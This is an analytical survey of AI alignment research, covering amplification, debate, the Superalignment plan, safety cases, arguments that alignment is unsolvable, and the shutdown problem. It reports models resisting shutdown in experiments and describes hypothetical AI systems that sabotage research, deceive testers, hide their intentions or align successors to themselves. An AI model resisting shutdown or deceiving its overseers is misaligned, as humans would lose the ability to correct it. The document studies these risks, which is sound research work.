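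"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" aims to highlight "a few concrete safety problems" and does not claim that solving its five problems would solve AI safety as a whole. A reader who takes the five for a complete list has added that premise. The problems also interact. A robot that can seldom ask its owner about stray objects will learn to predict the owner's answers. Those predictions become a new objective that the robot can game, or that fails when the robot moves to another building. The paper treats privacy, fairness, economics and policy as separate work that it supports, and does not assume that technical work is enough. Sociotechnical critics later objected to drawing the line there.

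Researchers still use the list's terms, but they have not finished solving its problems. Scalable oversight is now a research field, and reward hacking is still common enough that developers report how often their newest models do it.

### Amplification and a question about paint

Iterated amplification divides the question that a model has to answer into easier subproblems, then combines their solutions to build a training signal. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for a person to judge. They showed that it worked on algorithmic tasks, where the right way to break up the problem is known.

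Suppose someone wants to know how much paint a village hall needs, and nobody may spend more than a few minutes on any part of the question.

- How many litres does the hall need?
  - What is the area of the walls?
    - How long are the walls in total? *40 metres*
    - How high are they? *3 metres*
  - How much does a litre cover? *10 square metres*
  - How many coats? *Two*

Each person passes their answer up the tree. The person dealing with area, who hasn't seen the hall, receives 40 and 3 and reports 120 square metres. The person at the top, who hasn't seen it either, receives 120, 10 and 2 and reports 24 litres.

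Amplification turns such a tree into training data, in rounds:

1. A person answers simple questions alone, and developers train a model, M1, to imitate the answers.
2. The person tackles harder questions with copies of M1 as assistants, sending each copy a sub-question and combining what comes back. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes this team of person and model as Amp(M).
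3. Developers train a second model, M2, to produce the team's answers directly.
4. The person works with copies of M2, and the cycle repeats.

Each round adds a level to the tree that the model imitates, but no person has to judge anything larger than one step. If every question has three sub-questions, M2 imitates four short pieces of thinking, M3 thirteen, and M6 364.

The plan rests on what Ought, a nonprofit research group, called the factored cognition hypothesis. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes it as breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks", which is the division premise applied to thought. In a talk transcribed by Ought (2018), Andreas Stuhlmüller imagined people working for perhaps fifteen minutes each, in separate workspaces that exchange only questions and answers. Such a system can run any algorithm, but it is uncertain whether people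 who each see one fragment would ever come up with the right one. His example of a hard case was a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who has done the earlier exercises has built up intuitions that are not written down anywhere, and it wasn't clear to him how fifteen-minute workers could replace those intuitions. He presented the decomposability of thought as an open question, so Ought was relying on the premise without claiming it was true.

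Errors travel up the tree along with the answers. If the person who measures the height replies "10", in feet, the next person reports 400 square metres and the hall gets 80 litres of paint, even though both people above the mistake did their work correctly. Suppose each of the 364 steps in the larger tree has an independent 1% chance of such a mistake, and any mistake spoils the final answer. The final answer is then right about 2.6% of the time (0.99^364). Asking three people each question and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate per step to about 0.03%, which makes the final answer right about 90% of the time. But that works only if the three make different mistakes. If the question didn't mention metres, all three may answer in feet. Training can also pass on errors, since M2 learns from answers that include M1's mistakes.

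Ought (2020) tested a small version of the checking problem by having participants judge arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Together they could tell some valid arguments from some invalid ones by spotting implausible steps in the arguments for false claims. This partly supports the checking premise, but only for short, structured arguments.

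Stuhlmüller didn't rely on the answers to subproblems recombining automatically, although this looks almost automatic in a tree, where each answer feeds into the question above it. He called a chain of steps that people endorse "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour, but a much better place to start than a process nobody can see.

Ought later turned to Elicit, a research assistant that became a separate company. Developers have mostly trained their models on results, the approach Stuhlmüller had already described as dominant. Decomposition is still used to make reasoning easier to inspect. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, language models answered each sub-question in a fresh context so that they could not use information from the original question. This made the written steps a more faithful account of how the models reached their answers.

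### Debate

Answering every question in a full tree takes a lot of work, and one wrong answer can spoil the result. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to use the same tree with less work. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. If one says 24 litres and the other says 80, the first can challenge the area, then the height, and the judge has to measure only one wall. The debate follows a single branch of the tree, and each debater has a reason to steer it toward the other's mistake.

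Irving and colleagues supported this with a result from complexity theory. Suppose the judge is an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can settle the questions in the class NP, whose correct "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check, if one adviser supplies a proof. It can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, if two debaters play optimally. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

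A board game of limited length shows why. White can force a win if White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another move, and so on until White wins. There are far too many possible games for the judge to search. But if the debater who says White can force a win plays White, the other plays Black, and both play perfectly, they produce a single game and the judge only has to look at the final position. If White can force a win, that position will always be a win for White. Every question in PSPACE can be restated as a game of this sort.

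For these questions, the theorem proves the recombination premise, which most plans have to assume. Checking one final position is enough because the rest of the tree guarantees that honest play leads to the right one. The theorem does not cover people, but Irving and colleagues proposed by analogy that a human judge who can reliably settle a small final step could, with the help of good debaters, settle questions far beyond the judge's own reach. The analogy holds only if eloquence doesn't sway the judge at the last step and questions about alignment can be broken into such steps. Irving and colleagues said that whether debate works in practice depends partly on empirical questions about people.

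Assuming "optimal play" also means assuming that a debater can find the flaw in any false argument, however long the search would take. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described what happens when debaters can't, which they called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater offers a long argument that contains a flaw, without knowing where it is. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false, but has to point to the bad step to win.

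For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater can know this is false, because quick tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. But it can't say which range contains a factor, because that would mean making progress on factoring the number. If only one range does, a guess will be wrong 999 times in a thousand. In this case the honest debater could show the judge the quick test instead, but experts know many things that can't be demonstrated so briefly. The judge also can't reject every argument of this form, because when a number really is prime, all thousand claims are true. So the checking premise fails even though each step is clear enough to judge on its own.

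Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a reply in 2025, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then has to say which estimate is wrong and in which direction, and the debate continues there. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% chance of being free of factors. Over a thousand ranges, the remaining 0.1% chances add up to one expected factor, which is what the honest debater believes. The estimator never has to locate the factor, and if the prover doesn't know where it is either, the prover has no estimate to attack. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

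The guarantee has a condition, *stability*. In simplified form, small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must produce only a small change in the probability of the conclusion:

if |p′ᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ ε for every subclaim i, then |P′(conclusion) − P(conclusion)| ≤ δ, with ε and δ both small.

Now suppose the number is prime. All thousand subclaims are certain, and an estimator who puts each at 99.9% is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for the game to penalize reliably. Together, though, these errors make a certain conclusion look very doubtful. An argument that needs every one of a thousand steps is therefore unstable, and the protocol may fail to establish a true conclusion that has no stable argument. An argument from an average is stable, because changing each of a thousand measurements by a tenth of a point changes their average by no more than that. The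 theorem replaces a general assumption about checking with a specific one, that the claim being checked has a stable argument. It doesn't show whether the important claims in alignment research have such arguments.

Most trials of debate have used much easier tasks. Irving and colleagues began with a toy experiment in which debaters revealed pixels one at a time to a classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters who had read a story and human judges who had not. For comparison, other judges questioned a single consultant, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024).

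| Trial | Judge | Comparison | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Classifier shown six pixels | Pixels chosen at random | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | One consultant | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | No help | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Weaker language models | No help | 48% | 76% |

These are large gains, but in every row the debaters could see something that the judge could not. A judge who has not read the story benefits from hearing the right passage quoted. The alignment problem is mainly about judges who have the evidence but can't follow the reasoning. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks in 2024 and found that debate beat a single consultant throughout. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone on reading tasks where the text was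 hidden from the judge, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where nothing was hidden. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that a single round of human-written arguments did not help people answer hard reading questions. So the experiments support the checking premise when the judge is missing facts, but leave it in doubt when the difficulty is following the reasoning.

### Superalignment

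OpenAI's Superalignment team divided up its research work, and Leike's 2026 argument developed from the team's four-year plan. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was unusually open at the time about what the plan assumed.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Jan Leike on OpenAI's massive push to make superintelligence safe*, Leike said of aligning superintelligence, "Maybe this problem isn't even solvable by humans who live today." He therefore assumed only that people can align the next model, which can help align the one after. He argued that people could check the work because evaluating it is easier than producing it. His examples were a buyer who can pick a good smartphone without being able to build one and a manager who can tell whether an employee is doing well. He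 granted that scientists sometimes misjudge work and that fake research can go unnoticed for decades. The smartphone comparison is also weak because the maker of a bad phone is not usually trying to influence how customers judge phones, whereas Leike himself worried about a model that nudges researchers into trusting techniques that don't work.

Leike told AXRP that an automated researcher would not need long-term goals, because people could give it small, self-contained tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment or suggesting what to do after a paper, and then combine the results with "some general recipe". The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that nobody can choose the next experiment well without the whole project in mind. Leike answered that the prompt could include the broader goals, and that people would judge each suggestion when it was made, rather than waiting four years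 to see how the project turned out. That answers the worry about a model with long-term goals of its own, but the plan still depends on a recipe for combining the results, which nobody had written.

Leike also rejected the idea that solving the technical problem would be enough. He said that even if every company aligned its systems perfectly, the systems might maximise shareholder returns while the rest of humanity was left behind.

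The team did not last long enough to test any of this. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike said that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024), which also reported that several other safety researchers left later. The plan also required OpenAI to keep funding it, and OpenAI stopped before any of the five premises had been shown to be false.

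### A safety case, and a problem for every discipline

The UK's AI Security Institute has written down how the parts are meant to add up. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving considered an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs has four main claims:

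1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The first claim could fail if a model avoided trying the strategies that training was meant to reward, so the sketch requires guarantees about exploration. The second rests on theorems about debate and on the assumption that human judges are good enough. The third depends on continuing to train the agent during use. The fourth makes the others easier to meet, because occasional mistakes are acceptable if no single one is a disaster. It also means the conclusion does not cover decisions where even one mistake is unacceptable.

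Buhl and colleagues called their argument a sketch and listed the open problems that researchers would have to solve to make it convincing, so they treat all four claims as conditional. This form has an advantage over a list of research topics like the one in *Concrete Problems*, because a reader can see which claim fails if researchers don't get a particular result. For example, if no one can show that good debaters are honest, success on the other three claims doesn't make the agent safe.

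The institute's Alignment Project, a fund that opened in July 2025 with £15 million, divides alignment further. Its research agenda restates parts of alignment as questions for separate disciplines. Complexity theorists get questions about debate protocols, learning theorists about what training can guarantee, game theorists about incentives, and cognitive scientists about how human judges go wrong. In February 2026 the institute announced a first round of 60 projects in eight countries. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, and its new backers included OpenAI and Microsoft.

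The project relies heavily on the division premise, because a complexity theorist can work on a protocol for years without meeting a cognitive scientist. This separation may cause problems with the stability condition, for example. The condition is a natural assumption in a proof, but other researchers have to find out whether real arguments satisfy it, and a third group has to find out whether human judges give sensible probabilities. Buhl and Pfau were also among those who warned in 2026 that ten sound papers can all mislead if they share one false theory. Researchers from several disciplines are less likely to share a theory than copies of one model are, which counts in the project's favour, but they are also less likely to notice when their definitions don't match.

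### Several problems with one name

Different people use "the Alignment Problem" to mean different things, although these plans are all presented as dividing one problem. Grietzer (2024), in an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, listed six problems that go by that name, including preventing an AI takeover, making AI reasoning intelligible, getting systems to solve problems as specified, and ensuring that AI leads to good long-term outcomes for society. Anyone who treats one of the six as central relies on a theory of how it relates to the other five, but seldom states that theory.

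Grietzer's main example was a view he associated with Berkeley researchers in the late 2010s, that the central task is to teach an AI what people value. On this view, success is effectively necessary for avoiding takeover and effectively sufficient for a good future. The second claim is the technical sufficiency premise. The view also depends on a version of the division premise, that engineers can work out how to give an AI values while somebody else decides which values to give it. Grietzer doubted this because a training method that conveys one kind of goal easily may convey another badly. He also doubted that learning people's values is necessary, since people are kind to friends whose life plans they don't fully know, or sufficient, since a system can understand what people value without caring about it.

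Tushita Jha, whose internal writing inspired that essay, has since developed the argument in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), which reduces the meanings to three ideals. A system meets the ideal of *task reliability* if it does what its developers or users want, *social judiciousness* if its use does not create or worsen harmful trends in society, and *takeover avoidance* if it doesn't pursue undesirable effects in the world. A future system might pursue such effects after hiding its real objective until people could no longer interfere.

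They claim that work on one ideal can set back another. Someone worried about misinformation wants models that make fewer factual mistakes, but someone worried about takeover may object that a model with a more accurate picture of its situation could more easily deceive its testers. Training a model to keep its written reasoning inoffensive makes it more pleasant to use but may teach it to hide its intentions. A recommender system that maximises clicks exactly as its designers asked is reliable, but it harms society if its users become addicted.

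Jha and colleagues consider the objection that the ideals mostly support one another in practice. They accept that some work serves more than one ideal. Filtering training data, for example, may help with both takeover avoidance and social judiciousness while reducing reliability only slightly. But they reply that even outside testing, which all the ideals seem to support, can target the wrong problem, as when an auditor checks a model for demographic bias and the danger is that it can copy itself. Their conceptual argument shows that conflicts are possible and gives plausible cases, but it doesn't measure how often conflicts arise or how large they are. Jha and colleagues propose such measurements, for example of how often training that reduces factual mistakes also improves the skills a model would need to scheme.

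The paper goes further than its examples allow when it compares the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which nothing can be at once. Two drugs can interfere with each other even though the patient could recover from both illnesses, and nothing in the paper rules out a system that is reliable, harmless to society and uninterested in taking over. The examples do count against a narrower assumption, that progress on each ideal can be measured separately and added up. If a laboratory reports that its model makes fewer factual mistakes, it has made progress on reliability. To count that as progress on takeover avoidance too, it would have to test whether the same training made the model better at deceiving its evaluators.

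## Checking arguments that alignment cannot be solved, or not in time

Pessimists about alignment make three kinds of claim, which need different premises. Some say a solution will come too late, some say piecemeal work won't produce one, and some say none is possible. Those who think time will run out accept the existence premise, since people can only miss a solution that exists. Those who object to piecemeal work usually accept it too, but deny the division or recombination premise. Only those who call alignment unsolvable deny the existence premise, and several of the proofs they offer are about whether a solution can be checked rather than whether one exists.

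### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* argues that AI will very probably kill everyone. He denies that alignment is impossible, though readers often take the essay to mean that it is. He writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work in practice. Many optimists would not defend so strong a claim that a solution exists. He would also accept a powerful system with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, so pointing out that alignment need not be perfect does not answer his argument.

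The essay is a list of some forty points. The main argument runs roughly like this:

1. Within about two years of the first group, several others will be able to build AI that could kill everyone, so one careful developer can't prevent it by holding back.
2. Stopping the others would take a very capable AI, because a weak and safe one couldn't do it.
3. Developers have to train that AI while it is too weak to be dangerous, then use it when it is strong enough to be.
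4. Some faults appear only at the dangerous level.
5. A serious fault at that level kills everyone, so nobody learns from it.
6. Alignment therefore has to work on the first critical try, against faults that nobody has observed, and the field is not on course to manage this.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict the checking premise in the case that matters most. A model that could not overpower its developers hasn't yet shown what it would do if it could, just as a cashier who has never been alone with the safe hasn't shown what they would do there. Yudkowsky's main evidence that behaviour changes with ability is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and this worked well enough until people became clever enough to invent contraception. Critics reply that gradient descent differs from natural selection. Yudkowsky answers that evolution is the only such process anyone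 has seen produce general intelligence. A single case shows that the change can happen, but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

The argument depends mostly on step 5, and Yudkowsky agrees that nearly all the danger comes from that step. He thinks people would solve the problem within a century if they had unlimited retries. A commenter on Hubinger's 2025 post denied step 5, arguing that new models are expensive to train and improve gradually, so none will suddenly gain a decisive advantage and developers can learn from many failures, as bridge builders do. Hubinger replied with a version of step 5 that needs no sudden takeover. A misaligned model could help design its successor, align the successor with itself, and leave any takeover to a later model. The critical try would then pass without anyone noticing. This version of the argument depends less on speed and more on whether people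 can detect sabotaged research.

Engineers sometimes succeed when they have only one try. NASA landed Viking 1 safely on Mars in 1976, on its first attempt. The engineers couldn't rehearse the landing, but they could test the parachute high in the Earth's atmosphere, where the air is about as thin as on Mars. They relied on dividing the problem into parts that would work together afterwards, an approach Yudkowsky doesn't expect to help with alignment.

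### A core that piecemeal work misses

Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that training tends to find it because false beliefs, about physics for example, lead to bad predictions, which training corrects. Nothing corrects a wrong goal in the same way, since a model with the wrong goal can do just as well on every training task. He therefore expects a model's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its alignment does.

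This is why he distrusts fixing faults one by one. Suppose developers train a system on arithmetic until it can add, then teach it that 222 + 222 = 555. It may give that answer when they test it, but the rest of its training implies 444, and the exception is likely to fail on problems unlike the ones they used to teach it. Several such patches could each pass their own tests and still all fail together. He argues that accepting shutdown is an exception of this kind for a system that is good at achieving goals, because a system that is switched off achieves nothing.

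The argument assumes that resistance to correction comes from the same core as the ability to plan, much as the answer 444 comes from addition. If a system can plan well without resisting correction, the patches may hold. Language models are some evidence that this is possible. Hubinger's critic pointed out that capable models so far behave more like a crowd of people than like the ruthless optimisers earlier pessimists expected. But developers are training models harder and harder to succeed at long tasks, and if such a core exists, this training is the most likely to bring it out.

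The essay's textbook claim, that simple working ideas exist, is also in some tension with its claim that alignment has no simple core for training to find. Both can be true if a method is short to write down but ordinary training would never arrive at it. Yudkowsky supports the first claim mainly by analogy with neural networks, which researchers built for decades around a complicated function when a much simpler one worked better.

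### Research that has to happen in order

In 2022, Soares argued that some alignment research is serial, meaning that each step depends on an insight from the one before. In his view, extra people can't make up for lost years on this research, so work that brings powerful AI closer can do harm even if it also produces some useful safety research.

Suppose alignment needs S years of steps that must follow one another, and P researcher-years of work that people can share out. With n researchers it takes

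T = S + P/n years.

Hiring more researchers saves a lot of time at first, then almost none. If S is 15 and P is 285, thirty researchers need 24.5 years, three hundred need about 16, and three thousand need just over 15.

Soares accepts that a solution exists and that the work can be divided into parts, but he denies that people can do enough of the parts at the same time. His argument depends on S, the time the serial steps take. Nobody has measured S, and nobody can until the field knows roughly what the steps are. Under Leike's plan, an automated researcher could shorten S by thinking faster than a person. If it worked through the serial steps ten times as fast, 15 years would become 18 months. Soares's argument would then depend on whether people have such researchers, and trust them, before dangerous systems arrive. The same kind of bottleneck could also slow research on AI capabilities,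 which matters for arguments about takeoff.

### Passing the easy version of the test

Hubinger's case is more moderate. He thinks current models are well aligned, and he puts less than even odds on catastrophe from each of the routes he describes. But he argues that developers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem. When a model adopts a bad character today, people can easily tell. Developers have not yet supervised systems that understand the work much better than people do, or seen what happens after far more training on long tasks that reward a model for gaining resources and staying in operation.

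Good results on the easy version are weak evidence about the hard one unless methods that would fail later also tend to fail now. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of scaling. If it scales, it passes today's tests 95% of the time, and if it doesn't, it passes them 80% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that it scales to only 54%. If methods that don't scale passed only 10% of the time, a pass would raise that chance to 90%. Much of the disagreement between Hubinger and the optimists is about which of these two pass rates is closer to the truth.

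His critic defended Leike's chain of models, in which each model helps to align the next, as a kind of induction. Hubinger agreed that this is the main hope, but said that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to catch alignment problems, and he worried that the gap between one model and the next keeps growing. Another commenter, who had worked on an index that combines many benchmarks, replied that whether the gap grows depends on the units. If successive models can handle tasks of one, two, four and eight hours, the gaps in hours grow, but each model is still one doubling ahead of the last. The induction depends on which measure tracks the difficulty of supervision, and neither Hubinger nor either commenter could show which one does.

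### Stopping until the problem is solved

*AGI Ruin* says that deciding not to build dangerous AI would at best delay it, unless progress in hardware and software halts everywhere. Yudkowsky later called for something close to such a halt in a March 2023 article for TIME. He argued that people were not on course to be ready in any reasonable time, and that ordinary engineering standards would shut the whole field down. MIRI now wants a complete halt to work on AI "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved".

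A proposal to halt AI development "until" alignment is solved assumes that a solution exists and that somebody could recognise it. If no solution exists, the halt is a permanent ban. If nobody can recognise one, the halt could end too early or never end. In its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, MIRI gives as one reason not to rely on a well-funded crash programme its doubt that such a programme could "correctly identify adequate solutions". MIRI therefore doubts that people could recognise a solution in a hurried effort, but its proposal requires that they could in a slow one. These positions are consistent if a long delay would improve people's ability to judge solutions as well as find them. A mature theory might do this, as it does for bridges. But MIRI's own search for such a theory went slowly, and its position needs some account of who would declare the problem solved, and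 on what evidence.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, reads MIRI as treating alignment as something people can solve once and for all, and holds that alignment is instead an ongoing task. MIRI's sentence doesn't strictly require a permanent solution. A hospital that suspends surgery until it has dealt with an infection only needs a standard for reopening; it doesn't have to assume that infections will never return. Similarly, MIRI could settle for alignment good enough to resume development under supervision, though it would still need a test for "good enough". Whether a halt could be justified without either premise is a separate question.

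### From the halting problem to harmful machines

Claims that alignment is impossible often start from the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. This is easy for some programs, such as one that counts down from ten. But a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem stops only if the theorem is false, and mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove the theorem true.

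In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose there were such a procedure, called Halt. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary, which reads the text of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program would stop if it were given its own text. Contrary runs for ever if Halt outputs yes, and stops if Halt outputs no. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore runs for ever if Halt's output is that it stops, and stops if Halt's output is that it runs for ever. Halt is wrong either way, so it can't exist. Computer scientists call such a question *undecidable*.

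In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Printing "hello" is one such property. To find out whether a program P stops, we could write a new program that runs P silently and then prints "hello". The new program prints the word exactly when P stops, so a perfect test for printing "hello" would also solve the halting problem. Similar reasoning works for the other properties.

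In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) adapted the argument by replacing "hello" with a harmful action. Their program HaltHarm runs any chosen program in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then harms people. HaltHarm is harmful exactly when the chosen program stops, so no procedure can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless. To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that such a machine could run any program, might receive any program as input from the world, and is capable of at least one harmful action. They conclude that no algorithm can always let the machine act when acting is harmless and stop it when acting is harmful.

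This defeats the checking premise in its strongest form, which requires one procedure that is always right about every program. It does not affect the existence premise. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge gave the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. CSER also noted that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no general procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers need to understand the particular program they are building, which they can design to be easy to understand. Even Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can control advanced AI, grants in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

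Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change can't be restricted in this way. CSER answered that those problems aren't arbitrary, and that developers could build even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs. This is less reassuring about AI agents that write and run their own code. A time limit helps, because anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. Finding out whether it would do harm in those steps, in a world nobody can fully simulate, may still be hopeless in practice. CSER concedes that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice, and calls that a great potential source of risk.

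One of the paper's illustrations, about busy beavers, is now out of date. A busy beaver is a very simple program, with a fixed number of internal states, that does as much as possible before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers, and the preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), mentioned about 40 five-state machines for which nobody had been able to determine whether they stop. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled all of them. It determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops, and proved with the proof assistant Coq that the longest-running one to stop takes 47,176,870 steps. A complete answer was therefore possible for a restricted class of machines, even though the general problem is undecidable. But this was the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years, and the machines are far simpler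 than any AI model.

### Agarwal's trilemma

Real models have limited memory and finite precision, so strictly speaking the halting problem doesn't apply to them. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, concedes this and offers limits that do apply. An ideal checker would be *sound*, meaning it never certifies a misaligned system; *complete*, meaning it never rejects an aligned one; and *tractable*, meaning it runs in polynomial time, like the judge in the theorem about debate. Agarwal argues that a checker can have any two of these properties but not all three.

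Part of the argument is about computation. Even for simple neural networks, deciding whether every possible input leads to an acceptable output is NP-hard. This means that no fast method works in every case unless P = NP, which few complexity theorists believe.

The other part is about evidence. Suppose a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and approves it if it is above some threshold. If the system counts as aligned when it approves at least 95% of inputs, its threshold must be 0.05 or lower. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is then aligned and one with 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. If no test falls in that range, both systems give the same test results, and a sound checker has to reject both. Any n tests leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide where the threshold could lie.

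This second part is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the checker lacking certain information. If the boundary is known to be at 0.05, a checker can put a test right there and settle almost every case at once. The proof also assumes the checker has access only to outputs, but one that could read the system's parameters would find the value 0.04 directly. The argument does apply to large models today, because nobody knows where the boundary is or how to read alignment off the parameters, but better interpretability research could change that. The result about computation would still hold, and it is enough to establish the trilemma by itself.

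Agarwal goes on to describe what a checker can achieve by giving something up:

| What the checker gives up | Example of a method | What a good result is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Exact solvers for small networks | A proof, if the solver finishes |
| Full coverage | Calculating bounds on outputs over a chosen region | A proof for that region only |
| Certainty | Red-teaming, benchmarks, audits | An estimate of how often the system fails |

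Agarwal tried the middle method on a tiny network with 32 hidden units. The method certified up to 49% of the region where the network was supposed to behave safely, and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. The network scored 95% on a grid of test points, so it may not have been safe everywhere. Agarwal places all current alignment evaluations in the bottom row.

### Verified parts and ordinary safety

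*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the trilemma to finite hardware and bounded settings. It argues that a system simple enough to certify is no longer general, so a developer cannot have both a guarantee and a general system. But its proof is about the worst case. It shows that some specifications are too hard to check, and developers can often choose others. Checking becomes PSPACE-hard in that worst case, but PSPACE is also the class of questions that a limited judge can settle with two perfect debaters. A result about a lone checker therefore does not rule out checking with debaters. Großmann thinks general guarantees are out of reach but accepts that these results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

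Developers also don't have to verify the whole system. Suppose an AI agent can make payments only through a small program that refuses anything above £100. Engineers may be able to prove that the program enforces this limit whatever the agent does. The proof wouldn't cover payments made outside the program, so the agent might still persuade an employee to make a larger payment by hand. A proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI aims for broader guarantees by checking a system against a mathematical model of the world, but these guarantees can be no more reliable than the model.

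Most everyday safety involves no guarantee. If 3,000 random trials produce no failures, a tester can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, because a system that failed that often would pass all 3,000 only 5% of the time (0.999^3000). This method works however hard the system is to analyse, but it assumes that real use resembles the trials and that the system doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. It also provides little evidence about failures so serious that one in a million is too many. Alfonseca and colleagues noted in their preprint that people run billions of unverified programs without disaster, but doubted that we can assume the same of superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, because a superintelligence might try to look safe and ordinary programs don't.

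*The Alignment Trap* (2025), by Jasper Yao, makes the bolder claim that, under general conditions, impossibility results for perfect safety still apply when people allow a small rate of error. That may be true of proving that an error rate is low in every case, but people can still estimate an average rate by sampling. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves accept that approximate methods might get the error arbitrarily close to zero.

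*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* considers how much communication people and AI systems need to agree approximately on a set of objectives. With enough objectives or participants, the amount becomes impractical however much computing power they have, so nobody can encode all human values. The paper also gives algorithms that reach agreement in more limited cases, and recommends choosing which objectives matter most. Its result rules out one very ambitious solution but is compatible with the premise that less ambitious ones exist.

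### From an unsolved shutdown problem to catastrophe

Concluding that an unsolved technical problem will lead to catastrophe requires further premises. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, looks for them in one well-known case, the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when asked, doesn't try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This problem matters to arguments about extinction because it answers the objection that people could just switch a dangerous AI off. Thorstad points out that to answer this objection, the difficulty has to arise where the agent's actions would otherwise destroy humanity's future, so an example of an agent that avoids shutdown to finish some homework isn't enough.

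The usual argument is that staying switched on helps an agent achieve almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals, and that concern for people's wishes could outweigh self-preservation. A catastrophe would also badly set back many goals. The pessimistic conclusion therefore requires the further assumption that the agent cares little about human welfare or preferences.

The experimental evidence has a similar gap. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction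 cut its rate to 2%. In a follow-up, a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. As Thorstad observes, nothing in the task was harmful, and much of the behaviour looks like confusion about instructions. This is fair, but it is not very reassuring that a system may need such careful wording before it will stop.

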